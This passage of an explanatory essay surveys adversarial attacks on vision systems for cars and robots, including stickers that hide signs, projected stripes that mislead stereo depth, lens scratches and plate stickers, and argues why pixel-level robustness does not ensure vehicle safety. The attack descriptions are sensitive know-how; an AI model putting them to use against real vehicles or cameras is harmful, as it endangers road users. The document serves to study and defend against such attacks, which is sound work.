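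*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports a much broader test on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. The researchers reproduced three published methods for making a sign undetectable and ran each on two openly available object detectors, which gave six patterns. They printed the patterns and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. One car could read both kinds of sign and the other three could read one each, so there were five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tested every pattern with every pairing, 30 combinations in all, and drove each one three times.

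The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks. The reported rates also predicted poorly which attack would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, failed on all four cars, while one of the two successes came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9 percent.

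Wang and colleagues trace part of the difference to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and suppose that the attack fools the model on each stretch with probability p, independently of the others. Then

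chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A car's memory of the signs it has detected makes hiding a real sign harder and planting a fake one easier. With p = 0.5 and five stretches, hiding succeeds 3 percent of the time and planting 97 percent. Papers that average the success rate over all distances would report 50 percent for both. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to measurements on research models, assuming an attacker with full access. The estimated success of one hiding attack fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, and that of another from 87.1 to 45.1 percent.

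But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop sign had a memory, and none of the six patterns worked on the one car without a memory. The test conditions also made signs easier to recognise. The cars drove at 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park used for the tests, so they had about 22 seconds to recognise a sign over the last 50 metres. At 30 mph they would have had less than four. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car stopped, and they did not try fake signs on the cars. The study is good evidence that published attacks seldom carry over to products, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do after buying the same car and practising on it.

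### Light, stripes and scratches

Attackers can also change what the camera receives without touching a sign. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) reviewed attacks on a vehicle's training data, models and inputs. They judged the inputs the most exposed, because patches, printed signs and lamps are cheap and require no access to the vehicle's software. Their ranking compares the effort attacks require, not the number of incidents on the road.

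Some of the attacks in the review are hard for people to notice but make large changes to pixel values. One uses LEDs that flicker too fast for the eye to see. A typical camera records an image row by row, so the flicker can leave stripes across the picture. Another uses patches that are inconspicuous by day and light up in a car's headlights at night. In a simpler experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign.

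Stripes can also mislead a vehicle about distance, as University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reported in September. The research, led by Sara Rampazzi, concerns stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways between them. For lenses a distance B apart, with focal length f measured in pixels and a shift of d pixels,

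depth = f · B / d

If a stereo camera has a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and its lenses are B = 0.12 metres apart, a point that shifts by 12 pixels between the two images is 10 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 16 or 8 pixels and place the surface at 7.5 or 15 metres.

Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system of the vehicle behind judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Training a model to ignore pixel changes of 8 levels would not help much, because the system can mismatch stripes in the same way even when pixel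 values change slightly. The team instead changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

Attacks that work digitally do not always work when printed. Xing, Cao and colleagues, in *DepthVanish*, found that simply repeating an optimised texture misleads stereo systems in digital tests but works poorly as a physical patch. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports more success with a texture covering a vehicle. In photographs taken with a pair of phones, the vehicle blended into the background of the estimated depth map.

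*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that scratches on a camera's lens cover can serve as an attack by shifting the estimated depth. On a commercial stereo camera, affecting one of the two views was enough. The paper also tested adversarial training by fine-tuning depth models on scratched images, but new scratches optimised against the retrained models still worked.

Adversarial patterns can also be easy to see. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen brought a car wrapped entirely in a loud pattern to the DEF CON hacker conference. Motorionline's *Toyota Yaris ‘invisibile’* (2026) reports that the wrap fooled 11 recognition algorithms. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, says more cautiously that the patterns, which Swearingen also makes for clothing, can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

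Only some of these effects have been shown on products that people can buy:

| Attack | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit signs, 2019 | Commercial sign reader in a car | Fooled it consistently |
| Patterns that hide signs | Four commercial cars | 2 of 30 combinations worked, both on one car |
| Scratched lens cover | Research models and a commercial stereo camera | Shifted the estimated depth |
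| Projected checkerboard | Several sensors and models, and a real vehicle at a test site | Made part of a vehicle seem closer |
| Texture over a vehicle | Research stereo models | Blended the vehicle into the background |
| Sunlight from a mirror | Sign classifier in a research study | 30 km/h read as 80 |

Attacks on commercial multimodal models, covered earlier, belong with the product results too, and they did use small perturbations.

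### Whether pixel-level robustness is at least necessary

Defenders of the research often answer that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient. An attacker who can change a pixel by 100 levels can also change it by 8, so a model that fails at 8 is not secure against that attacker. The same reasoning applies whenever the attacker's options include all the small changes.

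The logic holds only if the attacker can make every change in S. Someone with a roll of stickers can turn a few pixels black or white but cannot adjust the sky behind the sign by 3 levels, so they cannot produce most of the small perturbations that PGD searches. A model could therefore withstand every possible sticker and still fail under a faint digital perturbation that nobody on the street could produce.

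The argument is also about the model, while safety claims are usually about a whole system. Suppose a car runs a stop sign only if its camera misses the sign and its map omits it, and the map omits 1 percent of signs. Even if an attacker could make the camera miss every sign, the car would run only 1 percent of them. A robust model that missed a quarter of attacked signs would reduce this to 0.25 percent. So would a map that omitted only 0.25 percent of signs, even without a robust model. Robustness therefore helps, but whether the car needs it depends on the risk its designers accept and what the other safeguards cost.

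That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and many cars may not have the second one. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that sign recognition uses anything besides the camera in 12 of the 13 leading US brands that offer it. In those cars the main safeguard is the driver. Cars meant to drive themselves vary widely in their sensors. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four laser scanners and six radars for Waymo's current system, and cameras and radar but no laser scanner for Tesla's.

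Extra sensors help only if the software compares their evidence before combining it. If it combines raw data or intermediate features before checking each sensor separately, a disturbance in one sensor can affect the shared result. Cross-checking is easier when the software first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data, although it may lose some of the benefit of interpreting the data together. An attacker may also target the comparison. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that fools combined camera and laser systems by keeping the false data consistent with the camera's images.

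Robustness to pixel changes is necessary when one model's output decides the outcome and an attacker controls the pixels, as with an upload filter that publishes every image it passes. For a car with other, independent ways to detect a junction, it is one useful safeguard among several.

### The value of a clean benchmark

Another defence of the small-perturbation problem is that it was never meant to describe real attackers. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended it in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that this has not happened, because the best solutions train directly for the chosen norm.

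In a 2018 experiment, researchers attacked the leading defence of the time for handwritten digits, the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues. They left each digit unchanged but put no limit on changes to the background. The model's accuracy fell to 0 percent, though a person could still read every digit. A cruder attack, which drew random lines across the image and used only the model's answers, typically found an error within about six attempts. The dataset was very simple, so these results do not establish how today's much larger robust models would do. But they directly tested whether robustness to small pixel changes would carry over to other kinds of change, and for this model it did not.

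A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that the problem stayed popular because its definition fits in one short equation and people can work on it without specialist knowledge of an application. Researchers still design attacks of this kind, for instance in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Having a fixed limit on the size of the change helped critics show more clearly that one defence after another only masked its gradients. Goodfellow also defends small-norm research as basic science that may matter for security later. These benefits still don't justify a manufacturer citing a leaderboard score as evidence that a product will withstand attack.

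### Images that software reads unseen

An attacker has no reason to hide changes in an image that nobody will look at. If somebody will look but has never seen the original, the image only has to seem ordinary. The most practical reply is that hidden changes are a threat where software now reads vast numbers of images that no person inspects closely. Taken literally, that reply is wrong about when an attacker needs to hide changes.

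Still, attackers may choose a small perturbation because it is convenient. On a road, someone has to print it, and it may not survive the weather or a change in viewing angle. Online, a program can easily add it to a file and leave the picture almost undamaged, which suits someone who wants to post a forbidden image. Perturbations of 8/255 computed on open models already mislead commercial multimodal models about half the time. Gilmer and colleagues compare the effort of such perturbations with that of simpler attacks, which are far easier for stop signs, but the difference is much smaller online. A robust filter would take away the attacker's most convenient method, but how much that helps depends on the next best one. Someone pirating a boxing match, for example, can crop the video and lose very little.

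Some drivers also now have a reason to alter their licence plates subtly. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues thought drivers wouldn't bother to do this to fool speed cameras, because a misread plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. They thought a driver would prefer simulated mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph. But police now also use camera networks that log passing cars, and a driver who wants to stay out of the log benefits from a misreading that nobody reviews. That driver also has a reason to keep the plate readable to police officers. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) concerns a product for this purpose, whose users could still go to jail in Florida. As with stickers on a stop sign, robustness to pixel changes of 8 levels doesn't guarantee that a model will read such a plate correctly.

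## Why distance in pixels does not track what an image shows

Pirates and phishers can exceed a budget of 8 levels per pixel value because a picture can change a lot and still show the same thing. A change within a budget can also turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, and a model that is robust within that budget will then keep its original answer, which is now wrong.

### A shift of one pixel

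A change that nobody would notice can lie far outside both kinds of budget. For example, a 224×224 photograph might show a black area meeting a white one along a vertical edge. If the camera turns very slightly, the edge moves sideways by one pixel, and one column goes from black to white. Every value in that column changes by 255 levels, about 32 times a budget of 8. The column has 224 × 3 = 672 values, so the ℓ2 length of the change is √672 ≈ 26, more than eight times the largest radius in the smoothing results above.

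Networks do get such pictures wrong. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel change altered the answers of then-current networks about 30 percent of the time. The researchers had shrunk each picture and placed it inside a larger frame, a format absent from the networks' training data, so the figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use.

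Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a small camera movement more closely. They cut a 224×224 window out of a 256×256 photograph and moved the window, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the worst one-pixel shift changed the label 6.6 percent of the time for DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, and 14.6 percent of the time for OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures rose to 15.8 and 34.8 percent. They also found that, for about 40 percent of images, a one-pixel shift can change which other photograph of the same class is closest in the model's internal representation. That test is much stricter, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two photographs that are almost equally close.

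Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that does not involve a pixel budget. Their program scores every window in the picture by a fixed formula and classifies only the window with the highest score. A shifted picture contains almost all the same windows, so the same one usually has the highest score. The method lowered DINOv2's rate of label changes from 6.6 to 1.3 percent, but also lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points.

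### Keeping the old answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied the opposite failure. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the model's answer stays the same:

f(x′) = f(x), although a person would give x′ a different label from x

The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Excessive invariance causes adversarial vulnerability*, which argues that deep networks react too much to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too little to many that are relevant.

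A simple digit classifier shows how a defence can cause the problem. Suppose it turns every pixel with a value below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before it classifies the digit. Most values in MNIST are already close to 0 or 1, so this barely reduces accuracy and makes the classifier very stable. But an attacker can take a white "1" on a black background and add the strokes of a "4" in a grey just below 0.5. The classifier then turns the new strokes black and outputs "1", while a person sees a 4.

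To attack real models, Jacobsen and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit with a different label, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then changed the test digit to look more like that one. One version of the attack could change about 26 of the 784 pixels by any amount, while the other could change every pixel value by up to 0.3. Forty people labelled the resulting images, and their most common answer differed from the original label for 55 percent of the images in the first version and 21 percent in the second.

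On the successful images from the second version, all six models kept the old answer every time, with a single exception. One of the six was an ordinary network without any defence, so this result shows that errors exist inside the budget but not that defences cause them. The evidence that defences cause errors comes from the first version, where the ordinary network agreed with people on 54 percent of the images and a model built to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed on only 38 percent. But that gap is about nine images, and another defended model agreed on 58 percent, slightly more than the ordinary network.

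*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues more broadly that the two kinds of error trade off against each other. A robustness certificate does not help, because if a digit can become a different one within the certified limit, the certificate guarantees that the model will keep giving the old label.

### When a budget forces errors

Suppose two pictures x and x′ have different true labels and lie within ε of each other. A model that is robust at x gives x′ the true label of x, so it gets x′ wrong. No training method can make a model both robust at x and correct on x′, because the conflict follows from the definition of robustness.

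Suppose a signal lamp counts as lit if its pixels are brighter than level 128, and in one photograph they are at level 132. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 levels can lower them to 124, which makes the lamp in the new picture unlit. A classifier that now answers "unlit" is right, but its robust accuracy falls because the answer is scored against the original label, "lit". *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) states that robust accuracy measures stability and not correctness. Even a perfect classifier would have a robust accuracy below 100 percent on any test set that contained such a lamp.

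Once the budget is large enough to reach pictures with other labels, making a model more robust to pixel changes therefore makes it less correct. The budget at which this happens varies. The digit attack that could alter every pixel value could change each by about 77 levels, roughly ten times the customary 8 for CIFAR-10, and Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to confuse than others. At 8 levels most pictures avoid the problem, but the estimate that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images lose their label suggests that the budget is already too large for some.

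Choosing a better number does not always help. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph, labelled "tennis ball", that also contains a strawberry. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 24.3 is almost invisible. Another, of length 23.2, removes the ball and leaves the strawberry. Any ℓ2 budget that includes the invisible change also includes the removal of the ball. (The case is a little unfair, as they admit, because "strawberry" was arguably a correct label from the start.)

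### How far robustness carries over

A budget that leaves out most harmless changes might still be useful if robustness to changes within it carried over to changes outside it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, using five kinds of attack on networks of the same design. Two were limited by the two norms. The other three altered the coefficients stored in a JPEG file, bent the picture slightly, or recoloured it. They set the limits so that people noticed the five kinds of change about equally often. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 ImageNet classes, and its last column gives the share of images on which a network withstood all five attacks.

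| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Spatial | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Perceptual distance | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Training against ℓ∞ changes helped a lot against recolouring but barely against bending. Training against ℓ2 changes helped against a wider range of changes. These networks are from 2020, and today's robust models would probably score higher, but robustness still drops quickly outside the limit used in training. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six robust ImageNet models from RobustBench against ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, four times the leaderboard's limit. The models' accuracy fell to between 4 and 25 percent.

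*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that a model that withstands larger worst-case ℓ2 perturbations provably withstands more random noise too. The same review finds that this conclusion does not extend to many natural changes, because the norm is a poor measure of them.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked more generally when robustness to a set of changes S extends to a larger set T that the developers did not foresee. They split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and measured how far the features of one image can move within T:

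V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

When the attacker's options grow from S to T, the average worst-case loss rises by at most V(h, T) times a constant, which depends on how steeply the final classifier and the loss can change. Developers who do not know T cannot compute V(h, T), but they can measure the same quantity over S and train the model to keep it small. This helps only if limiting how far the features move within S also limits how far they move within T. If S contains only the unaltered image, for example, the features never move within S, but they may still move far within T.

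### Blur, weather and unusual photographs

Other tests measure how well a model handles changes that occur without an attacker. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to 50,000 photographs. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains artistic and other unusual depictions of familiar objects. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the study that introduced ImageNet-R found no single method that helped with every kind of shift.

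Other evidence is more hopeful. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 training methods in more than 100,000 models and found that a model that improved on one kind of shift tended to improve on others. The two findings are compatible, since a tendency across many models allows exceptions. They also found that two shifts at once usually did more harm than one, which matters outdoors, where fog and an unfamiliar street can easily occur together.

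A model can be robust to visible alterations without adversarial training against pixel changes. Of the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested on such alterations, the best was the largest version of DINOv2, which had no adversarial training. Its average failure rate was 10.3 percent, compared with nearly 50 percent for an older standard network. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained that older network on pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The training helped with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles but not with masks in new colours. Six people named over 93 percent of the most heavily masked pictures correctly, while the best models in that comparison misidentified about 13 percent of the pictures that people got right.

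Multimodal models have the same weakness. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (*Same Answer, Different Representations*, 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, about 14,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and then altered the pictures. Shifting a picture changed the answer in 6.2 percent of trials, and rotating it in 12.2 percent. Printing a recommended answer on the picture changed the model's answer most often, in 19.2 percent of trials, but that works more like an instruction than a change to the scene. For 37.6 percent of the pictures, at least one alteration changed the answer.

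Shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so average accuracy alone would have hidden most of the instability. The model answered 61.7 percent of the original questions correctly, and many of its answers may have been close to guesses that any disturbance could change. Larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable. Zimmerli and colleagues found that failure rates fell with size for image classifiers, but the tasks differ too much to tell which pattern is more general.

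Familiarity also seems to matter. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model of 2025, on tasks with characters turned by 90 degrees. The model did worse with Gujarati characters than with letters in Times New Roman. This suggests that it handled rotation partly by recognising the letter, which would not help with an object it had never seen.

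### Measuring distance with a network

If pixel distance is the wrong measure, researchers can try to replace it with one that follows human perception. The version that Laidlaw and colleagues used is called LPIPS. A program runs both images through an image network, collects the outputs of its internal layers, rescales them, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

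To check the measure, they showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". They then ran adversarial training with a limit on d in place of the pixel budget. The resulting network, shown in the last row of the table above, withstood all five attacks on 32.5 percent of the images, although it had trained on none of those attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for ordinary training.

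The new budget allowed stronger attacks than those five. When Laidlaw and colleagues searched directly for the most damaging image within the perceptual limit, accuracy fell to 2.4 percent for their best ImageNet model and 9.8 percent for their best CIFAR-10 model. The figures of 32.5 and 2.4 percent describe the same network, so a developer who quoted only the higher one would mislead. Dai and colleagues later improved on perceptual training by also penalizing the movement of features.

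### Directions that lead to other classes

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid networks and use the training photographs themselves. From a picture x, they call the direction towards any photograph x̃ of another class unsafe, because a long enough step that way changes the true label. The threat of a perturbation δ measures how far it goes in the worst of these directions:

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of ⟨δ, u⟩ / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂), where u is the direction from x to x̃

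Negative values count as zero. A threat of 1 means the perturbation has gone halfway to a picture of something else. For ImageNet, the method keeps 50 photographs of each class, so every picture has almost 50,000 unsafe directions.

In one example, four changes to a photograph of rose hips all have the same ℓ∞ size of 240 levels. On a measure called threat, extra colour saturation scores 0.38, random noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, and the fruit stays recognisable in all three. The fourth change, which turns the picture into something else, scores 3.16. Threat therefore puts the four changes in a sensible order, which ℓ∞ cannot do. However, a threat limit of 1 would exclude the motion blur, even though it is harmless.

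The measure can also miss a change in what the image shows. The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is never larger than the length of δ, so the change of length 23.2 that removed the tennis ball could reach a threat of 1 only if some stored photograph of another class lay within a distance of 46.4. In a 224×224 picture, that is a typical difference of about 30 levels per value. Unrelated photographs usually differ by more, so removing the ball would probably count as safe under this measure. The same problem arises with small objects and the digits on a speed-limit sign, because they take up few pixels.

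When Muthukumar and colleagues added a limit on threat to the 16/255 budget, the best RobustBench model's accuracy rose from 25 to 32 percent. They think this suggests that the limit removes unsafe changes. The gain may also come from a weaker attack, because they computed ordinary perturbations and then reduced them to meet the new limit. They invite other researchers to design attacks for the new measure, and until someone does, the higher figures are somewhat doubtful.

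### Generated and described variation

Fog or a change of facial expression has no simple formula in pixels, but an image generator G can produce it. The generator turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, and moving z in a suitable direction v gradually adds the fog. A certificate can then cover every picture along the way:

f(G(z + t·v)) = f(G(z)) for every t between 0 and 1

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods need a lot of training data for each kind of variation. The proof also covers only pictures the generator can make. If its fog is thinner than real fog, the certificate does not apply on the road. If the generator drops a distant pedestrian as it adds the fog, the certificate requires the model to keep an answer that is now wrong.

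Yang and colleagues propose using words instead. Their method applies to models that turn both images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and label an image by finding the class description whose embedding is most similar. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the space of embeddings. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane and leaves the rest alone:

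γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, r is the length of the rotated part, z⊥ is the part left unchanged, and φ is the angle. Each class's score is a simple wave in φ, so a program can compute exactly where one class's score overtakes another's. For one picture of gyoza, with the range of angles rescaled from 0 to 1, the label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa".

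This method needs no extra data, but it certifies a path through embeddings, not a set of photographs. The proof does not guarantee that a photograph of a more triangular gyoza has an embedding on that path, and an attacker who changes pixels can push the embedding off it. The switch at 0.77 may also not be a mistake, because a sufficiently triangular dumpling may look more like a samosa to people too.

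### Whether the measure can be attacked

All these replacements depend on some measure of what a picture means, and an attacker can look for that measure's errors. Muthukumar and colleagues note that others have successfully attacked the perceptual distances that networks compute. Such an attack can produce a large distance between two pictures that look alike, so that the budget excludes a harmless change, or a small distance between two that look different, so that the budget includes a change of meaning. Pixel distance fails in the same two ways, though the errors in perceptual distances may be rarer and harder to find.

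It is also doubtful that anyone can build a perfect measure, because doing so would be at least as hard as building a perfect version of the classifier whose robustness it was meant to define. Suppose a distance matched human judgment completely, so that every picture was closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one. A developer could then classify every new picture correctly by storing one labelled picture per class and choosing the label of the nearest. Muthukumar and colleagues face the same problem. They prove that a perfect classifier is robust under an ideal version of their measure, but computing that version requires knowing where the true labels change.

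A distance that is right most of the time can still improve training, as it did for Laidlaw and colleagues, but a guarantee against an attacker requires one that is right even in the worst case. A developer who certifies a model within a limit on perceptual distance therefore has to defend both the classifier and the network that computes the distance, and the attacker can use gradients against both.

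## Why a stable prediction does not make a robot or vehicle safe

Suppose researchers found a perfect measure of visual similarity and certified a car's camera software against every change that preserves a picture's meaning. The certificate would still cover only the software's output for a picture. The car's path also depends on its speed, its brakes and the program that turns that output into steering.

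### Three claims about a car in its lane

Consider a simplified car whose camera software h looks at an image x and estimates d, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre. The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8, so the car stays inside as long as d is between −0.9 and 0.9. Its manufacturer might make any of three claims:

- **Stability:** no allowed change to this image moves the estimate by more than a, so |h(x + δ) − h(x)| ≤ a for every δ in S.
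- **Accuracy:** on the roads and in the weather where people will use the car, the estimate is within b of the truth, so |h(x) − d| ≤ b, at least for a stated share of images.
- **System safety:** the car never leaves its lane, so |d| ≤ 0.9 at every moment of every drive.

Stability does not imply accuracy, because software that always reports 0 is perfectly stable. To show that the software is accurate, the manufacturer also needs evidence about the true offset, collected in the conditions of use. Accuracy does not imply system safety either. To show that the system is safe, the manufacturer must also describe what the car does with each estimate and set a limit on the errors that the accuracy figure leaves out.

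Suppose that ten times a second, the car's controller moves it towards the centre by a tenth of the estimated offset. If the estimate is wrong by e, the next offset is

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.1(dₜ + eₜ) = 0.9dₜ − 0.1eₜ

If the camera is slightly crooked, so that every estimate is 1.5 metres too far to the right, a car that starts in the centre drifts left and crosses the line on the ninth frame, in under a second. This happens however stable the software is, even if every image has a valid certificate.

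A camera with much less stable estimates can be safe. Suppose its errors follow no pattern but never exceed 0.9 metres. If the car is inside its lane now, its next offset is at most 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so it stays inside, and the same is true for every later frame. The estimate could jump by 1.8 metres between two nearly identical images, which would fail any reasonable stability test, and the car would still stay in its lane.

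### One uncertified frame in a thousand

Software that reads a camera ten times a second processes 36,000 frames in an hour. If 99.9 percent of them have a certificate, about 36 do not. This rate can sound very good or alarming depending on how it is phrased, and we can't tell which it is from the number alone.

The estimate may be correct on all 36 uncertified frames, even though the verifier failed to prove that it was stable. In the bad case, it is off by 5 metres on each of the 36 and exact on the rest. One such error pushes the simplified car half a metre sideways. If the bad frames are evenly spaced, the next one comes 100 seconds later. The controller brings the car back to about 6 centimetres from the centre within two seconds, so the car never leaves its lane. If two bad frames come in a row and err in the same direction, the offset goes from 0.5 to 0.95 metres and the car crosses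 the lane line.

Errors from a camera tend to cluster, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. Low sun or a patch on the road surface affects every frame while it is in view. If all 36 bad frames occur in a row, they last 3.6 seconds, and a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 108 metres in that time.

How the controller responds to errors matters as much as how the errors cluster. Suppose the car brakes hard whenever a single frame shows an obstacle, and the 36 errors are false obstacles scattered over the hour. The car will make 36 emergency stops on an empty road. If it waits for three such frames in a row, and errors are independent, it will brake for a false obstacle about once in 28,000 hours. Waiting also delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres of road at the same speed. It does almost nothing to prevent false stops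 when the errors arrive in one long run.

The 99.9 percent figure may also not hold on the road if it comes from recorded driving. In a recording, the next frame is the same whatever the software outputs, but on the road the system runs in a closed loop, where each output changes the car's position and therefore the next image. A car that has drifted towards the edge of the road at an angle gets images that are rare in recordings of good driving. The software may do worse on these images, so one error can make the next more likely.

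### Perception contracts

The proof that the erratic camera was safe used only one fact about the software, that its error never exceeds 0.9 metres. Researchers call a bound of this kind a perception contract when it is enough to prove that the whole controlled system stays safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the definition in two parts. Let s be the state of the vehicle (its position, speed and so on), w the weather and other surroundings, g the controller, and f the rule that gives the next state. Let R be a set of safe states, and let M(s) be the set of estimates that the contract allows in state s. Then M is a perception contract if

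conformance: for every s in R and every w in the stated range, h(s, w) is in M(s)

correctness: for every s in R and every estimate y in M(s), f(s, g(y)) is in R

In the lane example, R contains every offset up to 0.9 metres either way, and M(d) contains every estimate within 0.9 metres of d. The arithmetic above proves correctness. Conformance is harder because nobody has a formula for how fog or rain changes a neural network's output. In practice researchers check it on sampled data, as they did when they used such contracts to verify vision-based lane keeping, automated drone landing and formation flight.

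A contract also shows where robustness to pixel changes could be useful. Suppose the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the truth on unaltered images, and a certificate proves that no allowed perturbation moves it by more than 0.3 metres. Then under attack the error is at most

|h(x + δ) − d| ≤ |h(x + δ) − h(x)| + |h(x) − d| ≤ 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

which is within the contract. Stability, accuracy and the proof about the controller together give system safety, at least against that kind of attack. Both bounds have to hold on every image the car meets, including those it meets only because an earlier attack has pushed it off centre. A certificate for 99.9 percent of frames is not enough for this argument, unless the contract also allows for occasional larger errors.

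Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, build the controller around such a bound. They treat the error in the camera software's output as a disturbance whose maximum size depends on the vehicle's state. The controller then computes a path that satisfies the constraints under every disturbance within the limits, and it can route the vehicle through places where the images are more informative. They used it to drive a small ground vehicle around obstacles using its onboard images. The limits come from calibration data, so the guarantee holds only while the real errors stay within them, and an attack not represented in that data may well cause larger errors.

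### Acting on the worst plausible state

Engineers can check a contract in a simulator because the simulator knows the vehicle's true state. On the road nobody does. Miao and colleagues therefore turn the contract round and ask which states could have led the software to report y:

M⁻¹(y) = { s : y is in M(s) }

The controller then assumes the vehicle is in the riskiest of those states. For example, if the software reports a car 30 metres ahead, but the true distance in such conditions could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if the car were 22 metres away.

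They tested this on a simulated car that had to follow another vehicle and keep its lane. Three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering methods gave 54 scenarios. When the controllers received the true state, all 54 ended safely. When two widely used networks estimated the lane and the distance instead, only the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane.

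Miao and colleagues then learned the set of plausible states from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states, collected in three hours of simulated driving. With the correction switched on, 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios became safe, and the nine safe ones stayed safe. Scenarios that the car finished took 2.8 percent longer on average, so the controller was not simply crawling. Breaking the results down by steering method shows how much depends on what happens after the estimate:

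| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios before correction | Of these, safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

The camera software, the roads and the weather were the same in each row. Fifteen scenarios per row is a small sample, but a range from 6 to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance.

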